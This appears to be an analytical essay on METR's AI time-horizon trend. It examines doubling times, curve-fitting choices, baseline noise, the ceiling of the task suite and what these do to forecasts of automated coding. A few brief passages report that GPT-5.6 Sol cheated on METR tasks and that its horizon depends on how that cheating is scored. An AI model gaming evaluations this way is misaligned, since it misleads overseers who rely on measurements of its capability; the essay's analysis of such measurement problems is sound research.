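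METR wrote in its January note that adding random noise to the baselines had minimal impact on the results. It was referring to the sensitivity analysis in the 2025 paper, which was done when the best models had horizons of less than two hours and the suite had plenty of longer tasks. The March analysis doesn't contradict that finding, but it shows that the finding can't be assumed to hold for 2026 models.

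ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, which is roughly consistent with the SIMEX result for all tasks. The reanalysis is an unreviewed forum post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, but its agreement with METR's separate method makes it less likely that random error has a much larger effect.

### What the published intervals leave out

METR's 95% intervals don't include any of this uncertainty, because the bootstrap treats each task's human time as exact. Witkin is right to object to this, and METR makes the same point about its model in its March analysis. Witkin also argues that intervals for the human times would be enormous, and that the baselines are too biased and interdependent to calculate proper intervals at all.

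The uncertainty in human times is large for a single task, but a horizon draws on many tasks, so independent errors partly cancel out. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals for the models' horizons widened by only 14%. If the interval for Opus 4.6 widened by the same percentage on a logarithmic scale, it would grow from 5–66 hours to about 4–79 hours (own calculation).

Witkin's point about interdependence makes this result less reassuring. The same person often provided the times for several tasks, so one slow engineer could make all of them look longer. Researchers who estimate times for many long tasks may also all tend to guess too high or too low. More resampling wouldn't reveal such shared errors. To find them, METR would have to time people on more of the 26 long tasks that now have only estimates.

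## Do the curve fit or the ceiling of the suite produce the trend?

Neither the curve fit nor the suite's ceiling produces the trend, but both make its most recent part less certain. Replacing METR's success curve with another reasonable one can shorten the best model's time horizon by about a third, but it lengthens the doubling time since 2023 by less than 10%. The ceiling is a bigger problem for 2026 models, because the suite has hardly any tasks long enough to test them.

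### The penalty that METR removed

METR fits each model's success curve by choosing the horizon h and slope β under which the model's actual results are most likely. Until March 3, 2026, its software also subtracted a penalty for steepness, so it was really maximizing

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

Statisticians call this regularization and use it to stop a curve from following noise when data are scarce. METR now says that pulling the slope towards zero was not well motivated. It raised the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

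The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve still has to match the model's average success rate across the suite, so it pivots around a point near the middle of the task lengths. At that point a strong model succeeds more than half the time, so a flatter curve reaches 50% further to the right and the horizon gets longer. A weak model is already below 50% there, so its flatter curve crosses 50% further to the left. In symbols, with m for the task length at the pivot and L for the log-odds of success there,

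log h = log m + L/β

L is positive for strong models and negative for weak ones, so shrinking β moves their horizons apart. For example, if the pivot is at ten minutes and the slope is 5% too shallow, a true horizon of 12 hours is estimated as 15 hours and one of 3.5 minutes as 3.3 minutes (own calculation). Correcting the slope cuts the 15 hours by 20%, which matches the largest correction METR reported for a 50% horizon.

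This growing error overstated the growth rate only slightly. If it rose from zero for GPT-4 to the full 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, correcting it would lengthen METR's January doubling times from 131 to about 137 days for the trend since 2023, and from 89 to about 94 days for the trend since 2024 (own calculation).

Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in 2025 and found that the trend hardly changed. Their check was sound for models with horizons under two hours. The penalty began to matter only when models neared the suite's ceiling.

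### How failures on easy tasks lengthen a horizon

METR also tried changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but Opus 4.6 occasionally fails one. A failure lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success as where it gave 50% (own calculation). These failures therefore flatten the whole fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

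Replacing the failures with successes allowed METR's curve to steepen. The two pairs of horizons imply that β rose from about 0.6 to 0.9 and that the predicted success rate on a 30-hour task fell from 37% to 25% (own calculation). No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so few results at the long end constrain the curve. A few mistakes on tasks that take minutes can therefore affect whether a model's horizon appears to be 9 or 12 hours.

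METR found a substantial drop in the estimated time horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the suite's ceiling at the time. Using a horizon of 9 hours instead of 12 for that model lengthens the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 from 138 to 146 days (own calculation).

### Other curves for the same results

METR refitted its data with about ten other methods. Some keep the logistic curve but change one assumption. Others use a different formula, such as the Cauchy curve, whose thick tails allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. A third group, including splines and a rolling average, assumes no particular formula.

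Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varies by about 1.5x across these methods, and its 80% horizon by about 2x. METR's own curve puts the 50% horizon near the top of its range, since reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. If GPT-4's horizon stayed the same, a 35% cut for Opus 4.6 would lengthen the doubling time between them from 138 days to 150. Starting from GPT-4o, the doubling time would rise from 88 days to 97 (own calculations).

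| Curve | What it assumes | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | After correcting for noise in human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | Each model has its own slope | 12.0 h | 7.6 h |
| Reliability ceiling | No model succeeds more than 99.5% of the time | 11.2 h | 7.1 h |
| Weibull | Failure works like death in a survival study | 11.2 h | 6.8 h |
| Fixed slope | All models share one slope | 8.4 h | 7.9 h |

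The uncorrected horizons in the last three rows are calculated from METR's corrected values and reported percentage changes. The curves agree much better after the correction, which suggests that much of their disagreement comes from differences in how noisy task lengths affect them.

To see which curve predicts best, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each model's curve to its results on the other families, and compared the predictions with the held-out results. The fixed-slope logistic did best on both measures of error, though METR's own curve, the Weibull, and several others did nearly as well. METR concludes that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

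If all models share a slope, 80% horizons tell us nothing more about the doubling time, because each model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon and the two doubling times have to be identical. The ratio between the two horizons appears to have grown since early 2025, but under the curve that predicts best, that change is noise.

Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar test with 12 measures of accuracy. The fixed-slope logistic beat METR's usual curve on 11 of them, and their own two statistical models, which let difficulty rise unevenly with task length, beat the fixed-slope logistic on all 12. Most of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the curves nearly coincided. The refit therefore matters most for the GPT-4 generation, where trend fits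 to data since 2023 begin, though Nguyen and Fithian don't calculate a new doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). This is good evidence that the shape of METR's chart reflects real differences in performance. The match can't confirm the doubling time, because they chose the scale that made the scores fit the horizons best.

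The results are similar for mathematical puzzles. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* compares METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. Both curves give nearly the same ranking of models and similar horizons.

Redefining the horizon changes the doubling time far more than changing the curve does. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the human baseliners, which is where the human and AI success curves cross. That horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

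Most of that difference could come from the relative slopes of the human and AI curves. If both slopes stay constant, each doubling of a model's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by β(model)/(β(model) − β(human)) doublings. If the human curve were 72% as steep as the AI curve, a 6.8-month doubling time for the 50% horizon would become a 1.9-month doubling time for the crossing point (own calculation). The closer the two slopes are, the faster the crossing point moves, so small errors in either slope make a large difference. The human curve also depends on failed baselines, and people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

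### Can a theory of failure choose the curve?

A theory of how agents fail might show which curve is right. One idea is that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, which would make success fall exponentially with task length. Later analysts fitted Weibull curves and concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves can't establish that the risk of failure declines during a task. If each task has a constant risk but some tasks are riskier than others, nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the safer ones, so the combined curve flattens as if the risk were declining. The same curve can arise even when the risk rises during each task.

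Nguyen and Fithian report that a model's repeated runs at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would predict if runs were independent. Zhao uses this agreement to estimate whether risk rises or falls, and finds no model whose data show a decline. For the five leading models in TH1, the estimates point to rising risk. In TH1.1, that result disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. The method also requires several assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify.

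This dispute matters little for the doubling time. Zhao cites a preprint in which Mahendrakar argues that the 50% trend barely depends on which account of failure is right, but that every forecast at high reliability does. METR's refits are consistent with the first half of that claim, since they change most models' 50% horizons only slightly.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) shows how uncertain horizon estimates are at higher reliability levels. Moss fitted a model in which tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model of his own gave horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty.

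The three estimates for one model therefore range from 5 minutes to well over an hour. Moss treats the gap as a shift in level, not in growth rate. The 50% horizon doesn't have this problem.

### Too few long tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or longer. When a model passes most of the long tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite. METR therefore has to extrapolate the curve to estimate it, which leads to wide confidence intervals.

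| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 h | 0.5 to 1.8 h | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 h | 1.2 to 3.4 h | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 2.0 to 8.0 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 h | 2.8 to 12.2 h | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6.5 |

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy, because a bootstrap only resamples the tasks METR already has. The interval's upper end, 55 hours, is almost twice as long as the longest of those tasks.

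The ceiling could lengthen or shorten a horizon. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and lengthen the horizon, as they did for Opus 4.6. But if one of the five longest tasks had a faulty scorer, even a perfect model would fail a fifth of the tasks in that range, and its horizon would look too short.

METR's January doubling times mostly avoid this problem because the newest model they include is Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of about five hours. Any fit that includes 2026 models is more exposed to it. The table shows the doubling time to Mythos Preview at different points in that model's interval, treating early April 2026 as its release date (own calculations).

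| Horizon used for Mythos Preview | Doubling time from GPT-4 | Doubling time from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 156 days | 104 days |
| 16 hours | 138 days | 92 days |
| 55 hours | 113 days | 74 days |

A forecaster could read the top row as a slowdown and the bottom row as further acceleration. Entering 16 hours as an exact value isn't a safe compromise, because ordinary least squares would then treat "at least 16 hours" as a measurement of 16 hours. A regression for censored data would be better, because it assumes only that the true value is at least that high. Leaving the model out is also defensible, but then the trend stops just before the models forecasters most want to know about.

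Later measurements haven't solved the problem. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described Mythos Preview as the last point on the original chart, and METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. The June result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how METR scores cheating. The November update adds much longer tasks but reportedly doesn't include a new doubling time.

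### Does the logistic curve guarantee an exponential trend?

*How to game the METR plot* claims that the exponential trend is almost built into the method. It argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is nearly certain to continue the straight line on the log scale. As evidence, it estimates horizons from the models' overall scores alone, using the same logistic slope for every model, and gets much the same line.

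A time horizon is largely a rescaled test score. If METR's tasks were spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, they would cover 16.7 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon would add about six percentage points to a model's score. With a doubling time of 131 days, the score would rise about 17 points a year (own calculation).

But the logistic curve doesn't make models gain 17 points a year. If they gained half as many, the doubling time would be 262 days, and if the gains shrank each year, the trend line would bend downwards. METR fits each model's curve separately and doesn't use release dates until it draws the trend line. Nguyen and Fithian therefore describe the exponential growth as "entirely empirical".

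Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a more direct test. It used the same kind of logistic model to build two indices of AI ability, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code. Progress sped up on the mathematics index but was linear on WeirdML. If the logistic model determined the trend's shape, the two trends should have looked alike.

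The choice of scale matters more than the choice of curve. METR measures progress in doublings of human time, and steady gains in score look exponential on that scale. Measured as a percentage score, the same progress is a steady climb that stops at 100%, when a model passes every task. To continue the exponential trend beyond that point, METR has to keep adding longer tasks, and the result depends on how hard those tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to expect the roughly linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to hold for tasks longer than those in the suite.

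### Has growth really sped up since 2024?

Growth has probably sped up, at least on tasks that a program can grade, but nobody has established by how much. Kwa and colleagues (2025) had low confidence in the 2024–2025 trend because it was based on only seven leading models.

METR's later intervals give mixed support for an acceleration. The long-run doubling time of 196 days lies inside TH1's interval for growth since 2023 but outside TH1.1's. Neither interval accounts for the small number of models or for how people choose the starting date. Anyone who tries several starting dates and reports the steepest line will find some acceleration even in random noise.

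The early part of the trend is also uncertain, but probably not enough to remove the difference between early and recent doubling times. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon rose from 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes, doubling every 222 days. METR says GPT-2's true horizon could be anywhere from half a second to three seconds without affecting its main result. Those values give early doubling times of 171 and 243 days (own calculations), both longer than the 131 days since 2023.

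Epoch AI tested for a speed-up more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, including a straight line, a line with a break and several accelerating curves. It then checked how well each one predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the test. It did this for METR's horizons on TH1.1, its own index of AI capabilities, and the mathematics and WeirdML indices.

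On the first three, a single straight line did worse than the alternatives. The best description was one line for older models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. This held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which makes it less likely that METR's choice of models created the speed-up.

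Epoch AI calls its ranking of curves an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. The ranking can't give a precise growth rate because some of its early predictions come from only four or five data points, and several accelerating curves did almost as well as the two lines. The three datasets also cover mostly programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on answers a program can check. WeirdML, the exception, allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It may show what progress looks like when developers aren't training for the test, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

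*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) doesn't use METR's human times. It combines many benchmarks into one ability scale and searches for the date at which the trend changed most. That date was April 2024, after which ability rose 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the twofold increase the method required to count as an acceleration. A change in METR's doubling time from seven months to four would be a 1.75-fold increase in the rate of growth. Finding a similar change without human times is good evidence that errors in those times didn't create the speed-up. However, this result isn't fully independent of Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI's capabilities index uses a closely related method.

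Moss seems at first to contradict this. Moss compared four curves on METR's TH1.1 data: steady exponential growth, two that accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Under steady growth, the doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), or about 131 days, the same as METR's own estimate.

But Moss's comparison uses the TH1.1 data, which start in 2023, so it tests whether growth kept accelerating after that, not whether growth is faster than it was before. Moss also didn't fit a line with a sudden break, which is close to the model Epoch AI found worked best. When Kwa pointed out that METR had data going back to 2019, Moss added the older models and saw a kink around mid-2024 that no smooth curve followed well. The two analyses are compatible if growth changed pace once, around 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

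That kink came in 2024, as the best models' horizons were passing through the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where METR's scale can exaggerate growth. I fitted a line to the five 2025 models in METR's January table, all with horizons of an hour or more, to exclude that range. The fit gives a doubling time of 118 days, so growth stayed fast after models left that range.

The 95% interval for that line's doubling time, based on how far the five models scatter around it, runs from 76 to 257 days. It includes METR's 89-day and 131-day figures and the long-run doubling time of 207 days. More data from 2026 would normally narrow the interval, but the ceiling makes the 2026 horizons unreliable.

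## How far do the corrections move timeline forecasts?

Without METR's public tasks, a simple extrapolation reaches a one-month time horizon about five and a half months later. Also correcting for noise in the human times increases the delay to about nine months. Forecast dates depend more on which years forecasters fit, how long a horizon they think a milestone requires, and whether they expect growth to speed up. The last of these can move a date by more than 20 years.

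### Which doubling times do forecasters use?

Many forecasts from 2026 use a doubling time of about four months. The best documented come from the AI Futures Project, the group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland had cut his to 4.5.

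They made the change because the trend was faster on TH1.1 than on TH1, and because newer models had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024. They had also looked more closely at the rate implied by the older data. They mention no correction for leaked tasks, cheating or errors in the human times. They accept that METR's trend "has its flaws" but consider it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

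Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also says horizons are doubling "roughly every four months". *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. Both figures come from METR's published horizons, so they share any flaws that remain in METR's task suite.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the doubling time to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. They define this as an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The shorter doubling time was one of several reasons for these changes.

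### METR's date for a one-month horizon

METR's own forecast, by Kwa and colleagues, extended the slower long-run trend to a horizon of 167 hours, the working time in a month. They chose a month partly because new employees often finish onboarding and start to create value around then. A model with that horizon might be able to pick up context in the same way.

The paper's central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Only the interval in its discussion section, mid-2028 to mid-2030, matches that width; the introduction gives a range that ends in mid-2031.

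The date also depends on where the extrapolation starts. METR extended the trend line, which ran below o3's horizon. Starting from that horizon instead would bring the date forward by about half a year, to December 2028 (own calculation).

Kwa and colleagues tested their forecast date by making 10,000 random changes to the data for each source of error and recalculating the date each time. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the models. They also tried ten combinations of task weighting and curve-fitting penalty, and multiplied the human times by random factors. They found that horizons on their tasks were unlikely to be doubling much more slowly than once every eight months.

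Using only the 2024–2025 trend had a much larger effect, putting half the probability between late 2026 and the end of 2027, about two years before the central estimate. Kwa and colleagues warned that most of their uncertainty came from things the analysis left out, such as future changes in the trend and differences between METR's tasks and real work.

The analysis didn't test for contamination. abstractapplic's later reanalysis of private tasks did, and it delayed the forecast date by half a year to two years. Kokotajlo said that restricting the tasks delayed the date by only a few years, and called this a "(very minor)" update toward optimism.

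He was more concerned by abstractapplic's remark that METR's biases "consistently point in the scarier direction". The remark meant that METR's results probably overstated progress, so readers could treat them as an upper bound. He had first taken it to mean that AI was advancing even faster than the results suggested.

Removing the tasks with estimated lengths made almost no difference, which surprised abstractapplic. The forecast date for a one-month horizon was still before 2030 using all models, and before 2028 using only those since GPT-4o. The estimates looked unreliable, since METR's data listed the easy version of abstractapplic's own task as taking 18 hours and the hard version as taking 10. But most of the estimated tasks may have been too hard for any model at the time, so errors in their lengths would have barely affected the success curves. The result isn't reassuring about the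 2026 models, because their horizons depend heavily on long tasks with estimated lengths.

### The date after corrections

A line through two models is enough to show how METR's later corrections affect the date. The line runs from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, and continues to 167 hours:

days after Opus 4.6 = doubling time × log₂(167 hours / horizon of Opus 4.6)

On all tasks, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. A working month is 13.9 times as long, which is 3.80 doublings. At 138 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month after 524 days, in July 2027. The table repeats the calculation with METR's corrected horizons, and with its 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 (own calculations).

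| Horizon used for Opus 4.6 | Doubling time | Doublings to 167 hours | Date of one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 11 h 59 min | 138 days | 3.80 | July 2027 |
| Private tasks, 7 h 11 min | 153 days | 4.54 | December 2027 |
| Private tasks, corrected for noise, 5 h 20 min | 163 days | 4.97 | April 2028 |
| All tasks, METR's fit since 2024 | 89 days | 3.80 | January 2027 |

These dates show how sensitive the extrapolation is to its inputs. They aren't forecasts, because the extrapolation assumes steady exponential growth up to a horizon more than five times as long as any task in TH1.1.

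About 60% of the delay on private tasks comes from starting with a shorter horizon, and the rest comes from slower growth. The two-point line exaggerates the slowdown. A line through 12 evenly spaced models gives a doubling time of 144 days, which would move the private-task date from December to November 2027 (own calculations).

Sampling error can move the forecast date for a one-month time horizon further than both corrections combined. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. A line from GPT-4 through the lower end reaches one month in May 2028, and a line through the upper end does so in June 2026, which has already passed (own calculations).

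Starting from Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on METR's original chart, doesn't change the dates. If its horizon is exactly 16 hours, 3.4 more doublings at 138 days each again give July 2027. METR's March corrections didn't cover this model, but if they shortened its horizon by the same proportions, the other two dates would still be December 2027 and April 2028. The ends of the 95% interval for its horizon give October 2026 and February 2028 (own calculations).

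The forecast date for a one-month time horizon depends on how METR scores cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. If cheating counts as failure, a line from GPT-4 through Sol reaches one month in early 2028 (own calculation). If it counts as success, Sol had already passed one month by June 2026. METR considers neither estimate of Sol's horizon robust.

### Which years, and how long a horizon?

The forecast date shifts by about a year depending on the first year of data used to estimate the doubling time. I extrapolated from the published horizon for Opus 4.6 in each case. METR's doubling time since 2019 (196 days) gives February 2028, the one since 2023 (131 days) gives June 2027, and the one since 2024 gives January 2027 (own calculations).

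A later starting year can cancel out both corrections. A line from GPT-4o to the fully corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 reaches a one-month horizon in July 2027, as does the uncorrected line from GPT-4 (own calculation). Two forecasters could therefore agree on the date even if only one had corrected for leaks and noise.

The horizon a forecaster requires is also a judgment. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his four-month pace (own calculation). This makes the date earlier by slightly more than leaving out the public tasks makes it later in the table.

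It is hard to say which requirement is right. METR points out in its January note that the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. METR has no tasks that distinguish between these meanings.

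Requiring 80% rather than 50% success delays the date of a one-month horizon by more than both corrections do. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings short of a month. At AISI's estimate of 4.2 months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach a month in August 2028 and the 50% horizon in June 2027 (own calculations).

The two corrections also partly cancel out at the 80% horizon. Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 51, but correcting for noise raises it to 61. The net loss is 0.2 doublings, or less than a month at a four-month doubling time if the growth rate doesn't change (own calculation). These corrections should therefore affect a forecast like Kokotajlo's less than the table for the 50% horizon suggests.

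### What if the doublings get faster?

Some forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. METR accepts in its January note that there is a good argument for this. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. AI could also speed up growth by helping with AI research.

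Even a small change in the length of each successive doubling has a large effect over a long extrapolation. The next table starts from the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 and shows when the horizon would reach one working year (2,004 hours). That requires 10.7 doublings, the first of which takes four months (own calculations).

| Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Date of one-year horizon at 80% success |
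|---|---|
| 5% longer | September 2030 |
| The same | September 2029 |
| 5% shorter | December 2028 |
| 10% shorter | May 2028 |

Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, more than a year before steady four-month doublings would reach the time horizon he requires. Reaching it by mid-2028 would take an average of about 2.7 months per doubling (own calculation), so his forecast depends on progress speeding up. Correcting for leaked tasks cannot show whether that will happen.

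METR describes the AI Futures Project's model as "highly sensitive" to exactly how growth speeds up. Changing one parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. METR adds that there is little data on this parameter's value.

Other parts of the model can move the forecast more than these corrections, which add up to nine months in the 50% table. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding.

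Writing for METR in February 2026, Thomas Kwa described a simpler version of the model with eight parameters. It predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. That is a different milestone from an Automated Coder, so the dates aren't directly comparable. But the forecast shows that someone can trust METR's trend without expecting full automation in 2027 or 2028.

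### Forecasts that rely less on time horizons

The AI Futures Project has since moved away from forecasting with the time horizon. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagreed strongly about how much growth would speed up. Both problems would remain even if METR removed every leaked task.

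They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight, partly because they had a clearer estimate of the uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

For example, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The gain would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028 (own calculation).

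Leaked test tasks can't directly inflate the uplift estimate, but nobody has measured uplift precisely. Kokotajlo considered 1.04x roughly a lower bound for current uplift, while an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4x. With his other two inputs unchanged, those figures give forecasts of April 2030 and September 2027, respectively (own calculations). These dates are about two and a half years apart, much more than the nine-month shift from correcting the time horizon.

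For Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave "basically the same answer". If so, correcting the time-horizon part would change his combined forecast less than it changes that part alone. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters may have subconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their existing views. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this possibility, and reports that they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

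In November, the group forecast much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Once it arrives, a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months before the November forecast, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

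Their simple models extrapolate research judgment, self-reported uplift and the share of work that AI does at Anthropic, but not METR's time horizon. The biggest reason for the change was METR's November 5 report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI might account for around 80% of the acceleration.

This evidence could share some of the horizon trend's faults. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that an index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 might also have been unusually slow, making the later pace look more exceptional. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over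 more research tasks.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it considered the data proprietary and thought it could help competitors. Forecasters have therefore replaced a flawed but mostly open measurement with one that requires more trust in METR's judgment.

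In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi considers the shift toward earlier dates broadly right but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He points out that small changes in how fast exponential progress accelerates can change the dates dramatically. If he is right, a forecast for a single year would be fragile even if the underlying data were clean.

### Should the trend carry any weight?

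Witkin thinks METR's graph shouldn't influence forecasts at all. JustisMills, a LessWrong reader, took a milder view after reading abstractapplic's reanalysis, commenting, "There are just so many judgment calls at every level". JustisMills saw no strong reason to assume the errors cancel out and, if this were research in another field, would wait for more studies before forming an opinion.

The best evidence for the skeptics comes from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by about 20 months if horizons double every four months (own calculation). That is more than twice the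 delay from removing public tasks and correcting for noise.

A growing gap would move forecasts more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. Starting in October 2026, that would take until late 2029 at four months per doubling, or until early 2032 at METR's 2025 long-run pace of 207 days (own calculations). If growth on real work is even slower, forecasts for real work based on METR's charts could be many years too early.

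But four months is too short to establish a different growth rate. Researchers may also give AI harder or vaguer tasks as it improves, which would make its success rate on tasks of a given length rise more slowly. The 16-minute figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. These data are a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of task a company can delegate, but weak evidence about the long-run trend.

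Megan Kinniment of METR was most confident that horizons on METR's tasks follow some kind of exponential trend, less confident in the exact doubling time, and less still in the individual horizons. She was least confident about how far any of this applies to real software work. In his January note, Kwa stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the forecast of a one-month horizon in 2030, despite the limitations he described.

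That is a better basis for a forecast than giving the trend no weight. If both corrections to Opus 4.6 are right, the doubling time would have to average 434 days, more than twice METR's 2025 long-run estimate, for AI to first reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks at the start of 2032 (own calculation). Growth could slow that much, but the flaws already found in the tasks and human times are not a reason to expect it. The case for a one-month horizon arriving that late is stronger for real research, because the gap between METR's tasks and real research is much less certain than the trend on the tasks.
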